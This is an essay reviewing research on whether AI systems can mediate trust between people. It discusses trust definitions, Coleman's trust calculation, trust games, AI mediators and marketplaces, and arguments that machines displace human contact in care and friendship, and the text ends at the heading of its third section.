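# Trust in human-AI teams: can machines mediate trust between people, and how do they change the way people treat each other?

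## Trust between people and the places a machine can take in it

Interpersonal trust is one person's willingness to be vulnerable to another, in the expectation that the other will not take advantage. People show it when they lend money to a friend, admit a mistake to a colleague or leave a child with a neighbour. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in many such dealings. They draft messages in which one person asks another for a favour, recommend which applicant a manager should hire, and keep people company after a bad day. Some work in a human-AI team, in which at least one person and one AI system depend on each other for a shared task. Others mediate between two strangers on an online marketplace or two friends who are texting.

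People's trust in such a system is easy to confuse with their trust in each other once it is there, but the two can differ. Doctors may be so confident in a diagnostic program that they stop asking colleagues for a second opinion. A couple may think a mediation app is stupid and still get along better after using it.

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, distinguish a person's trust in the AI member of a team, in the other people on it, and in the team as a whole. In their experiments, with 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three, one member was either an AI system or a person. In pairs, people trusted an AI partner less than a human one because they saw it as less trustworthy. In teams of three, the study found no such difference in trust towards the team. These results concern trust in the AI member and in the team. To settle whether a machine mediates trust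 between people, a study would also have to measure whether two people trust each other more or less when they work with an AI system.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most influential definition of trust comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another". This willingness is based on expecting the other to do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other. Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, compared how psychology, sociology, economics and organisational research use the term, and defined it in nearly the same way, as an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other's intentions or behaviour. Both definitions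 treat trust as a state of mind. Trust may lead someone to take a risk, such as handing over money, but people take such risks for other reasons too.

The words about monitoring matter because people can cooperate without trusting each other. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a co-worker only because a powerful manager would punish the co-worker for any harm. This may look like trust, but the employee perceives little risk and so has little need to trust the co-worker. Confidence that comes from rules, monitoring or penalties is called assurance. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but nobody wants to bring that boss bad news.

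Reliance is a thinner notion than trust. To rely on a person or thing, such as a chair, is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whether or not one thinks it has goodwill. Some philosophers hold that people can rely on an AI system but not trust it, because genuine trust needs a partner who can have goodwill or answer to a commitment. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review that argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and point out that ordinary people talk differently. In one experiment, participants found it natural to say that they trust an AI and unnatural to say that they trust the moon. The philosophers' problem does not arise between two people, because either can have goodwill towards the other. It returns when a machine mediates between them and neither can tell how much of what they are relying on comes from the other person.

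Trustworthiness means the qualities or conduct that make trust in someone well placed. Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidates to ability, benevolence and integrity, and illustrate them with a junior employee considering a possible mentor. The mentor needs ability, which here means knowing the profession and who in the company should hear what. Integrity means keeping to principles that the junior finds acceptable. But a mentor with both might still pass on a confession of weakness because doing so helps the company, so the junior also looks for benevolence, a wish to do good to this junior in particular. A benevolent mentor without ability can also do harm, by telling the wrong person. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most at the start, when the junior knows little about the mentor beyond reputation, and that benevolence matters more as the two get to know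 each other.

Researchers make a similar distinction within trust itself. Cognitive trust rests on a judgement of someone's reliability and competence, while affective trust rests on emotional closeness and the sense that the other person cares. Georganta and Ulfert, who take the distinction from McAllister (1995), treat both as necessary for working together well. Zheng, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter?*, found that competence raised trust only where people rated the other person's character highly. An AI system can make almost anyone's work look more competent, but if that finding holds in general, this should do little to raise the trust of a reader who already doubts the writer's character.

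### Coleman's condition for placing trust

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, analysed trusting someone as a bet. In one of his cases, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. He needed £200,000 within half an hour, or a shipyard in Amsterdam would hold his ship over the weekend, costing him at least £20,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract or a signature.

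Three quantities settle such a decision for someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk. Let p be the chance that the other person proves trustworthy, G the gain if they do, and L the loss if they do not. Trust pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Coleman writes this as p/(1 − p) > L/G, and solving for p gives

p > L/(G + L).

Suppose someone is thinking of lending a neighbour a tool worth 60, and expects a favour worth 30 if all goes well. Lending brings an average gain only if p, the probability that all goes well, is above a threshold of 60/(30 + 60), or two thirds. With p at 0.7, the average gain is 21 − 18 = 3. With p at 0.6, there is an average loss of 6. If the neighbour leaves a deposit of 45, the possible loss falls to 15 and the threshold to one third, although the neighbour is no more honest than before.

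People often know p less well than the other two quantities, so, as Coleman stresses, they look for information when deciding whether to trust. The Hambros manager described the decision as an equation whose one unknown was whether it would work out. Machines can affect several parts of this calculation. An AI summary of a seller's reviews changes a buyer's estimate of p without making the seller any more or less trustworthy, and an automatic refund reduces L, the buyer's potential loss.

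Coleman's condition treats the risk of betrayal like the risk of bad luck, but people do not. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) asked players for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would give up a sure payoff and trust a stranger. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, give the payoffs. Both people received 10 for certain if the player did not trust the stranger. If the player did, both received 15 when the stranger honoured the trust, while the player received 8 and the stranger 22 when the stranger did not. G is therefore 5 and L is 2, so Coleman's threshold is two sevenths, about 29 percent. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, people generally asked for 30 to 40 percent when chance decided the outcome, and for 10 to 20 percent more when a person decided it in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.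 In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, who tested players in those countries and in China, Oman and Turkey, attribute the gap to a dislike of betrayal in addition to the dislike of losing. If the other person hands the choice to an AI system, it is no longer obvious whether the truster is risking betrayal or bad luck.

### The trust game

Economists study Coleman's situation in the laboratory with the trust game, which is played for real money. A sender starts with, say, 10 and may pass any part of it to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver may return any part of it. If the sender passes 5, the receiver gets 15. If the receiver then returns 7, the sender finishes with 12 and the receiver with 8, so both have more than if the sender had kept everything. If the receiver returns nothing, the receiver finishes with 15 and the sender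 with 5. The two play only once, so a purely selfish receiver returns nothing, and a sender who expects this passes nothing.

Real players do better than that. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced this form of the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). They ran it with complete anonymity, so that neither reputation nor fear of punishment could explain what people did. Both players began with $10, so the receiver in the example above would have finished with $18. According to EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, 30 of the 32 senders passed something and five passed all they had; the average was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose senders had passed more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the sender had passed. Receivers returned $4.56 on average, so senders lost a little money by trusting them.

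Researchers usually take the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness, but both amounts also reflect other motives. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Cox in which some senders played a version where the receiver could give nothing back. These senders still passed $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game, so more than half of what looks like trust may be generosity. Receivers gave $2.06 to people who had not entrusted them with anything, compared with $4.94 to people who had. Jason D'Cruz (2025) argues in *What Does the Trust Game Measure?* that the game leaves the receiver's motive undetermined, so returning money doesn't justify the conclusion that a receiver is trustworthy. A receiver might simply like equal shares.

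The results also depend heavily on procedure. Johnson and Mislin pooled 84 runs of the game and found that differences in experimental protocol explain about 40 percent of the variance in trust and 30 percent of the variance in trustworthiness. Comparing conditions within one experiment therefore gives much better evidence than comparing averages from separate laboratories. A single anonymous round also cannot measure affective trust, which takes time to develop, or willingness to confide in someone.

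Some researchers have had an AI system play the receiver in the trust game. Everett and colleagues remark that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, which makes its side of the game hard to interpret. These games also test trust in the machine. To study trust between people, an experimenter has to keep a person in each role and place the machine between or beside them.

### Where a machine can stand

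The places a machine can take differ in what the people around it still have to judge about each other.

- Writer of messages: a tenant asks a chatbot to compose an apology to the landlord for late rent. This is AI-mediated communication, and unless the tenant discloses the help, the landlord may search for sincerity in sentences that the tenant did not write.
- Decision-maker for one side: the owner of a small shop lets an AI system approve or refuse refunds. Through such delegation a customer who trusted the owner receives a decision that the owner never made.
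- Teammate: an AI system takes jobs from the same queue as the programmers in a software group and reports its progress to them each morning.
- Facilitator or mediator: two flatmates who have quarrelled about cleaning each describe the problem to an app, which suggests a rota.
- Guarantor: a marketplace's automated system holds a buyer's payment until the parcel arrives. It lowers L for the buyer, much as Hambros, by taking on the debt, lowered it for the bank in Amsterdam that paid the shipyard.
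- Giver of support: a student who cannot sleep before an exam writes to a chatbot instead of waking a friend.

One system can hold several of these places, and the label "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) narrowed 552 search results to 53 experimental papers and sorted the teams in them into five types. They doubt that findings transfer easily from one type to another. In one of their examples, a person and a face-recognition system decide together who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI system carry out aerial reconnaissance photography. Trust between colleagues can be studied only in teams with at least two people, which rules out experiments that pair one person with one AI system.

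### Three views and five questions

There are roughly three views of what happens when a machine takes one of these places. The first is that machines can build trust between people by supplying the information, guarantee or calmer conversation that lets two people take a risk on each other. The second is that machines replace other people, so that people take to a machine the questions, favours and confidences they would have taken to each other. The third and most sceptical is that trust between people cannot pass through a machine, which may give them reliance and assurance but cannot carry one person's goodwill to another.

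The three views lead to different expectations on five questions:

1. Do people trust each other less when a machine writes or decides for one of them?
2. Can a machine in the group improve how its human members treat each other?
3. Do colleagues turn to each other less when they work with AI?
4. Do people seek less support from others once a machine offers it?
5. Do people care less for others when a machine can do the caring?

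## The view that machines can build trust between people

Nicholas Christakis, director of Yale University's Human Nature Lab, was an early advocate of the hopeful view. Christakis (2019) argued in *How AI Will Rewire Us* that "the right kind of AI can improve the way humans relate to one another". He thinks that a machine's conduct changes how the people around it behave towards each other, and that the change can spread to people who had no contact with the machine. Christakis (2023) predicted in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* that more and more phones would hold AI "co-bots" that learn what their owners are like and help them deal with other people.

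Researchers who put robots into small groups came to a similar position. Sebo, Stoll and colleagues (2020), in *Robots in Groups and Teams*, reviewed 103 papers on robots that interact with two or more people at once, and concluded that a robot's words and gestures affect how people treat each other as well as how they treat the robot. In their model, the robot's behavior changes how group members interact, which changes what the group achieves. One of the reviewers, Malte Jung of Cornell University, has worked on robots that support teamwork by "acting on a team's emotional dynamics", according to the Human Nature Lab's profile *Malte Jung*. He has since become more guarded. In the abstract of a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Machine-Mediated Teamwork* (2025), he grants that AI-written messages and similar aids can make work faster and exchanges more positive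 in the short term, but warns of significant social costs. Jung now argues against designing machines as "teammates", but still hopes that designers who understand these effects can build technology that is good for teams.

The people who build AI facilitators are more confident. Taylor Sorensen, a researcher at the start-up humans&, writes in *On joining humans&* (2026) that properly trained AI could serve as "an uninterested third party" that steers a discussion and helps people agree or overcome what separates them. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue for AI mediation in politics, which they hope will let far more people deliberate together than a human mediator could handle.

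### Advisers, guarantors and entrepreneurs

Coleman explains how a third party can help two people trust each other. In one example, a bank in Amsterdam paid a shipyard because it trusted Hambros, which knew the shipowner. According to Coleman, a specialist go-between needs a great deal of information about the people who want to be trusted and a very good reputation among the people who might trust them. The go-between can act as an adviser, a guarantor or an entrepreneur.

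An adviser contributes judgement. In another of Coleman's cases, a farmer's hay baler broke with rain on the way, and a neighbour asked a second farmer for help. The second farmer had never met the first, but baled the whole field and asked only for the petrol used. The neighbour's word had raised the second farmer's estimate of p, the chance that the first farmer would one day return the favour. If the neighbour had been wrong, they would have lost only credibility. An AI system acts as an adviser when it tells a new employee which colleague knows about export licences and doesn't mind questions.

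A guarantor takes on part of the lender's possible loss. In the example of a tool worth 60, lent in the hope of a favour worth 30, lending was worthwhile only if the chance that the neighbour would prove trustworthy was above two thirds. If a guarantor promises to refund half of any loss, L falls from 60 to 30 and the threshold falls to 30/(30 + 30), or one half. A lender who puts the chance at 0.6 now expects to gain 18 − 12 = 6 instead of losing 6.

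A guarantor who also puts the chance of repayment at 0.6 expects to pay out 0.4 × 30 = 12 per loan, and if the lender had to cover that with a fee, the lender would be back at an average loss of 6. The guarantee becomes worth selling to the lender when the guarantor knows more than the lender does. If the guarantor has records of the neighbour's past conduct and estimates the chance at 0.9 from them, the expected payout is only 3, and at any fee between 3 and 6 both expect to come out ahead. Hambros could act so fast because its manager made a point of collecting all the information available in his territory. Software has an advantage here because a platform can keep records on millions of strangers.

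Coleman calls someone an entrepreneur if they pool what several people entrust to them and put it to use. Investment banks do this with money. Sam Rayburn and Lyndon Johnson did it in the United States Congress with votes, which other legislators lent them because the two men kept their promises. Tessler and colleagues sketch a similar role for an AI system. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table that its members could accept, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for everybody. Residents would be trusting the system to combine their opinions fairly, although they could still reject the result.

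In Coleman's cases, the go-betweens had something to lose. The neighbour risked a good name and Hambros risked money, but software has neither to lose. The company that runs it bears the risk, so people who rely on the software's advice need some reason to believe that bad advice would hurt the company.

### Ratings and escrow

Online marketplaces have played two of these roles for years, with much simpler technology than today's AI. They use ratings to fill the role of adviser and escrow, in which the marketplace holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, to fill much of the role of guarantor.

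Airbnb requires a lot of trust, because its users let strangers sleep in their homes. "A well designed reputation system is key for building trust," its founder Joe Gebbia said, according to Shareable's *Stanford Study Reveals Reputation Counteracts Airbnb Users' Social Bias*. Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues (2017) tested whether reputation could overcome social bias in *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users*. Among a million requests from guests to hosts, hosts with better reputations had more diverse guests. Abrahao told Stanford News (2017) that platforms can build tools that strongly influence how people perceive each other and make markets fairer, especially for underrepresented minorities. One of the four researchers worked at Airbnb. The booking records alone cannot prove that reputation caused the diversity, since well-reviewed hosts may also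 have homes that appeal to more kinds of people.

In Coleman's terms, escrow lowers the threshold for trust by reducing what the buyer can lose. A buyer who sends an unknown seller 60 for a camera they value at 90 stands to gain 30 or lose 60, the same bet as lending the tool. If the marketplace returns the money when no camera arrives, the buyer loses only some time and patience. If that loss is valued at 6, the threshold falls from two thirds to 6/36, or one sixth.

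Ratings and escrow both lead to more deals, but only ratings give the buyer a reason to think well of the seller. Escrow provides assurance, which lets the buyer go ahead while expecting little of the seller. A seller who delivers hasn't proved much, because delivering was the only way to get paid. A defender of the hopeful view can answer that the two would never have dealt with each other without escrow. Once they do, the buyer finds out whether the seller packed the camera with care and described its scratches honestly, which escrow doesn't enforce. Coleman considers such first-hand evidence the most likely to lead to a correct judgement.

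Coleman also describes how reputations became inflated in the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s. Professors had little contact with graduate students but often talked about them. A professor would adopt a colleague's good opinion of a student, then treat the colleague's agreement as independent confirmation. The student's reputation would rise quickly, then collapse when somebody looked at the student's work. Ratings could inflate in the same way if guests copy the scores they have seen, and an AI summary of those ratings would repeat the error in more confident language.

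### How a machine might bring people closer

Ratings and refunds mostly serve strangers. For colleagues, neighbours and families, advocates of the hopeful view have other mechanisms in mind.

One argument for this view is that machines make considerate messages easier to write. Suppose a colleague has missed a deadline. An angry message takes ten seconds, while a fair one takes time and self-control. If an AI system drafts the fair one, the colleague has less to be defensive about and may answer in the same tone. After a few such exchanges, each has more reason to expect goodwill from the other. This last step is doubtful, because a kind message is weaker evidence of a kind writer when anyone can easily generate one. Experiments with AI-suggested replies test whether the improved tone still helps when people have that doubt.

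A machine can also find common ground. Tessler and several of the same colleagues built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that works from the written opinions of a small group. One model drafts many candidate statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The members then criticise the winning statement and the system revises it. Someone who thought the other side were fanatics may discover that both sides endorse the same statement. Members write separately and can remain anonymous, which may make them franker.

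The participants never deal with each other. Tessler and colleagues concede that fully digital formats may struggle to foster "trust, empathy, and reciprocity". They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. Two people could agree on a text in this sense and still not trust each other enough to lend a bicycle. For trust to follow, they would at least have to draw some conclusion about each other from the agreement.

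People can't judge the ability or goodwill of a team member who never speaks, so it helps to draw quiet members in. Software can track who has been talking and invite the others to contribute. A good chair does this too, but members may suspect a chair of having favourites. The Habermas Machine does not manage live discussion, which leaves speaking time to other systems or human moderators.

The argument for machines that admit mistakes is that they can go first. An employee who owns up to an error gives colleagues something to use against them, so everyone would rather somebody else did it first. A robot has no promotion at stake, so it doesn't face that risk. In Christakis's laboratory, a robot that apologised for its errors seemed to loosen up the people around it, and Sebo and colleagues describe a "ripple effect" in which a robot's show of vulnerability made group members more considerate.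 To follow the robot's example, people would still have to assume that the group will be as kind to a person who makes a mistake as it was to the robot.

Finally, machines may take over drudgery and leave people more time for each other. Workday's *Human Connection Portfolio* argues that AI gives people time to "connect, collaborate" and create. Workday sells business software, and its claim is a hope rather than a finding. The argument depends on people spending the saved time on one another, when they could as easily spend it on more work. Some drudgery also brings people into contact. Asking a colleague for last year's figures is a chore, but it is also how people in different departments get to know each other. Workplace data can show whether people gain more contact from the time saved than they lose with the chores.

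### What the view has to show

If the hopeful view is right, people who have worked with the machine will treat each other better even after it is gone. Good behaviour while the machine is running is weaker evidence, because assurance would produce it too. A fair test would assign groups at random to work with or without the machine, take it away, and then watch how the members share money, admit errors or ask each other for help. In an experiment with this structure that Christakis describes, players who had been able to let a machine swerve for them in a driving game were less willing to take turns giving way when they later drove without it. Evidence for the hopeful view would have to show a similarly lasting effect in the opposite direction. The older robot research provides little evidence on this, since at least three quarters of the experiments that Sebo and colleagues reviewed ended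 after a single session.

Studying how people treat each other also avoids disputes over definitions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on a popular podcast made about AI. On human relationships, only about a quarter of the pairs of optimist and pessimist conclusions contradicted each other. Part of the dispute was over what counts as genuine connection, which no experiment can settle. It is easier to agree on whether two colleagues help each other more than they did last month.

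### The unreliable go-between

The main objection is that a faulty go-between can damage the relationship it is supposed to help. Della Giusta (2008), in *A theory of trust based systems of intermediation*, discusses the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that when people rely on an agency to enforce their agreements, doubting the agency leads them to doubt each other. For example, if a marketplace's fraud filter keeps flagging honest sellers, buyers grow wary of them.

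Commercial interests can do the same damage without any malfunction. Coleman observed that the press and television had become intermediaries whose judgement the public trusted, and that they were likely to dwell on leaders' defects because exposing them won the largest audiences. A marketplace that takes a cut of every sale instead has an incentive to make sellers look better than they are. Christakis worries that "commercial imperatives" lead designers to build devices that make their users feel better without helping them face painful truths, which would be a serious flaw in a mediator between two people who have quarrelled. Sorensen's "uninterested third party" would also have investors. According to Johnivan (2026), in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*, humans& raised $480 million in seed funding.

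Even a builder without a commercial motive has to decide what the machine should aim for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects two criticisms of the Habermas Machine on this point. Volpe argues that a system that searches for consensus may work against deliberation, in which citizens should be free to reason together without reaching agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and method of combining opinions each build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

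Advocates can reply that human go-betweens have interests and make mistakes too. Hambros helped the shipowner because it expected future business. Della Giusta describes "trust brokers" who enjoy bringing people together and value the relationships for their own sake. Software has no such motive, but its builders can choose and test its goals. Sorensen grants that systems trained to hold users' attention, or to win approval after a single reply, are likely to do harm. Sorensen proposes training them on longer-term goals that people would endorse on reflection, including helping them form meaningful connections with others, but admits that this is much harder. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the system's predictions of their votes so that they can correct them.

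Both remedies depend on the builder's good intentions, whereas Christakis wants governments to test whether AI systems are aligned with human social interests. He compares this to the law requiring brake lights, which exists largely to protect the drivers behind. Outside testing answers the commercial objection better, because people don't have to take the company's word.

The reply narrows the hopeful view to well-designed machines. That makes it more plausible but also harder to refute, since advocates can blame any failure on the wrong kind of AI. To keep the claim testable, they would have to name the design they expect to work before the experiment, and say how long the improvement should last after the machine is removed.

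## The view that machines take the place of other people

Sherry Turkle, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has studied how people relate to computers since the 1970s, and she worries most about machines that work well. Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011) opens with the complaint that technology "suggests substitutions that put the real on the run". In an essay for Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), she describes how conversations about robot companions tend to go "from better than nothing to better than anything". People first say that a robot is better than nobody, since nursing homes can't find staff, but end up talking as if the robot were better than the staff. If Turkle is right, better design makes the problem worse, so advocates of the hopeful view can't answer her by blaming failures on bad design.

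Critics have since extended the worry from robots to chatbots that anyone can open on a phone. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, fear that people will come to see care as "a consumable service rather than a shared social practice". Besides comfort and advice, care in their sense includes taking responsibility for someone, getting something back, and being able to mend things after a quarrel. A chatbot gives comfort immediately and requires none of those three things.

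### Robots in the care of old people

Philosophers worked out much of the argument before chatbots could converse well. *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, starts with cleaners, who often provide much of the human contact that nursing home residents get. Old people living alone in Australia spent over 79 percent of their waking time by themselves, according to figures from 1999, so a robot cleaner could remove one of the few people they saw all week. The Sparrows also think that people feel in charge of their lives partly because another person takes their wishes seriously. Someone who tells a cleaner where the armchair should go would lose this with a robot, even if the robot moved the armchair just as well.

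Sparrow and Sparrow predict that robots will reduce human contact for financial reasons. A nursing home can use robots to help the same staff provide better care, or to look after the same residents with fewer staff. Staff accounted for 75 to 80 percent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and Sparrow and Sparrow expect managers to cut staff whatever the robots' designers intended. They do not object to machines that lift bedridden people or carry trays, as long as staff hours stay the same. Their case therefore depends partly on a forecast of what managers will do, which a law on minimum staffing could prove wrong.

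They also argue that companion robots deceive people. A resident who feels loved by a robot is happy because of a mistaken belief, and most people want to have friends, not just believe they have them. Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, find this argument too simple, because people can enjoy a robot pet while knowing what it is, much as they enjoy a novel. Turkle's interviews suggest they are right about this, though this does not reassure her. In Scientific American's *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, she said people had told her they would happily talk to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, if it could fool them a little better.

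Deception and displacement are separate complaints. A resident could believe that a robot loves her and still have a visitor every day, or know that it is a machine and lose all her visitors because of it.

### Four mechanisms

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish four ways in which a machine could displace people. These affect different people at different speeds, so evidence for one is little help in judging the others.

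The plainest way machines take the place of other people is by removing small requests. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) gives the example of people who ask a digital assistant for recommendations instead of family or friends. Losing one such request does no harm, but Coleman's condition shows how the losses could add up. Under this condition, lending a neighbour a tool is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. With 30 to gain and 60 to lose, the chance that the loan goes well must be above two thirds, and someone who knows nothing about the neighbour might start at one half. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from experience, puts the chance at (k + 1)/(k + 2) after k favours have all gone well. The estimate rises to two thirds when the neighbour takes in a parcel, and to three quarters when the neighbour also waters the plants. Lending the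 tool now brings an average gain of 22.5 − 15 = 7.5. If a parcel locker and an automatic sprinkler had done both jobs, the estimate would still be one half and lending the tool would not be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that people who are careful with parcels are careful with tools, but most people do judge each other in roughly this way.

If machines take the place of other people in this way, team members should ask each other for less help within days or weeks of a machine's arrival, starting with questions that have easy answers. Studies of teams that work with AI can test this by counting the requests. Any loss of familiarity would take months to show and would be greatest among newcomers, because long-standing colleagues already know each other. If requests fell but newcomers still knew and trusted their colleagues as well after a year as earlier recruits had, the lost requests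 had not been building familiarity or trust.

A good experience with a machine may also lead people to choose it again. Turkle (2018), in *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, recalls a 16-year-old girl who was considering a computer companion for the future. The idea did not excite her much, but she had found people disappointing, and now there were "options". Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, suggest that such a preference could grow because an AI system is always available, never tires and stays polite. Its users may begin to expect the same of their friends and forgive them less when they fall short. In *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, Nautilus quotes Laura Reiley, whose daughter had been confiding in an AI therapist before taking her own life. Reiley fears that AI companions make it easier "to avoid talking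 to humans about the hardest things".

If machines take the place of other people, the effect could show up within an afternoon. People who have just had a good conversation with a machine should choose it over an available person more often than people who have not. Experiments on path dependence (how one choice shapes the next) test this. The preference would matter only if it lasted after the novelty wore off. The Sharkeys mention ifbot, a talking robot that residents of a Japanese care home liked for about a month. It was then left in a corner for most of two years, and the director reported that stuffed animals were more popular. Today's chatbots are far better company than ifbot, but a two-week study would still miss this sort of decline.

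Helpers can feel less responsible for someone when a machine shares the work, even if that person dislikes the machine. The Sharkeys imagine a family saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". A son who can check on his mother through a robot's camera may feel less guilty about not visiting. Ghosh and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel less responsible for a judgement when they delegate part of it to a machine, even if the machine only advises. Human carers neglect people too, but Robert Sparrow points out in a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, that others recognise this as a moral failing. If a robot is present, the same neglect could look like an acceptable way of providing care.

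An experimenter could test whether families visit care home residents less because they believe a robot is keeping them company. Every resident would get a robot, but only half of the families would be told. If the informed families visited less over the next few weeks, even when their relative never used the robot, their belief would be the cause. Institutions would react more slowly, perhaps when a home sets its next annual budget. Research on empathy offloading examines a similar change in individual helpers, who make less effort to empathise because an AI system can do the comforting.

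The slowest mechanism is the loss of skill, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines this as losing skill at moral decisions "due to lack of experience and practice". According to *Rituals and Machines*, Vallor treats virtues as something like practical skills, which people acquire through repetition and feedback. A nurse has to know what a frightened patient needs, and can learn only from patients how to provide it so that they feel better. Vallor does not reject care robots, since one that takes over the exhausting work could leave nurses with more time to practise these skills.

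People learn to listen and to make up after a quarrel by practising with friends, whose demands Sparrow and Sparrow call "unpredictable, sometimes unexpected and often inconvenient". Talking to a chatbot does not require this practice. Adults with decades of friendships will not lose these skills in a month, so the effect should take years to appear and fall mainly on the young. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, 2025) cites a survey finding that 52 percent of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. A good test would follow such teenagers for several years, occasionally have them settle a disagreement with a stranger, and ask the stranger how well they listened. Asking the teenagers would be less useful, since people who listen badly may not notice.

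AI companions could also lead people to talk to each other more. Earp and colleagues think that shy or anxious people might use one to practise talking without fear of rejection. That would help them only if they then talked to people.

These differences in speed matter for experiments that take the machine away and measure the effects. People would probably start asking each other for help again the next morning, because they would have nobody else to ask, but they would still lack any skills they had never learned.

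### Displacement and filling a gap

Displacement means that contact with a machine replaces contact with a person that would otherwise have happened. A student who writes to a chatbot instead of waking a friend displaces that friend, whereas a widower with no family or friends who turns to a chatbot for comfort at three in the morning displaces no one, although both may get equally good advice. Earp and colleagues describe larger gaps in human support, such as regions with too few carers, or the days after a terrorist attack, when far more people need support than counsellors can see.

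Measuring displacement requires a comparison group, because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. Suppose people who receive a chatbot in autumn go from ten conversations a week with other people to seven by midwinter, while similar people without one go from ten to nine. The chatbot has displaced two conversations a week, and the weather or something else accounts for the third. The average can still mislead, because people who had no conversations at the start cannot lose any. Studies should therefore report results for isolated people separately.

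How good a machine looks also depends on what researchers compare it with. The Sharkeys remark that someone in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot but would benefit far more from friendly company. They suspect that some early successes with robot pets came from comparing the pets with nothing, and suggest comparing them with a visitor who sits and chats.

Defenders of the displacement view also doubt that a shortage of human carers is inevitable. In an interview with The Hedgehog Review (2012), Turkle asked, "But how did we get to 'there's nobody else'?" and answered that societies decide how much to spend on looking after the old. Similarly, Sparrow and Sparrow argue that surveys asking old people to choose between a robot carer and no carer misrepresent their options, which could include more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person. They propose giving a representative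 group of old people time to question both roboticists and their critics before voting.

Whether machines fill a gap or displace people depends on the length of the study. If a town buys companion robots for people without visitors, the robots fill a gap at first. If the town then drops its plan to pay for visitors, the robots have displaced the people it would have hired, but a six-month trial would record only the benefit. Still, waiting for visitors who might come in three years would not help people who are lonely now.

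The philosopher Grace Helton thinks a chatbot that fills a gap in someone's social life can do harm even if it displaces no one. In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), she argues that trying to be friends with a chatbot uses a central human capacity in a way that must fail, and that this is bad in itself, though relief from loneliness may outweigh the harm. A commenter on her essay objected that people who know the chatbot is not a friend, and use it to feel less lonely, get exactly what they wanted. The commenter thought a loss of skill was the more likely harm. Researchers can measure a loss of skill, but they could not settle whether Helton is right by counting visits.

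### Telephones, television and the internet

The main objection to the displacement view is that people had similar fears about earlier technologies. They worried that the telephone would end visits, that television would silence families, and that the internet would isolate its users. Yet people used the telephone to arrange visits, and many found friends online whom they would never have met otherwise. Tony Prescott, a robotics researcher, similarly argues in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care* that ethicists writing about care have described slippery slopes without showing that the harms are likely, and that they should also consider what could prevent them. The Sharkeys themselves suggest one safeguard, a limit on how long a person may be left alone with a robot.

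The usual reply is that older machines could not hold a conversation. A telephone needs a friend at the other end, and a television cannot ask how a job interview went. A chatbot can ask, so it competes with friends as someone to confide in. In 2006, Sparrow and Sparrow could still write that no robot held a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but that limit no longer keeps machines from taking the place of other people. Earp and colleagues cite studies in which people rated AI systems as more understanding than humans in some caring roles.

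Because a chatbot answers back, it could take a friend's place more easily than a television could, but this doesn't show that it does. A chatbot can also encourage people to talk to each other, for example by asking whether the user has told their sister about a problem. Whether it does so depends on the company behind it, and Earp and colleagues note that providers have an interest in keeping people engaged. A fair experiment would give one group a chatbot and another an equally absorbing television series for the same half hour every evening. If answering back makes the difference, the chatbot group should confide less in their friends after a few months than the television group.

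## The view that trust cannot pass through a machine

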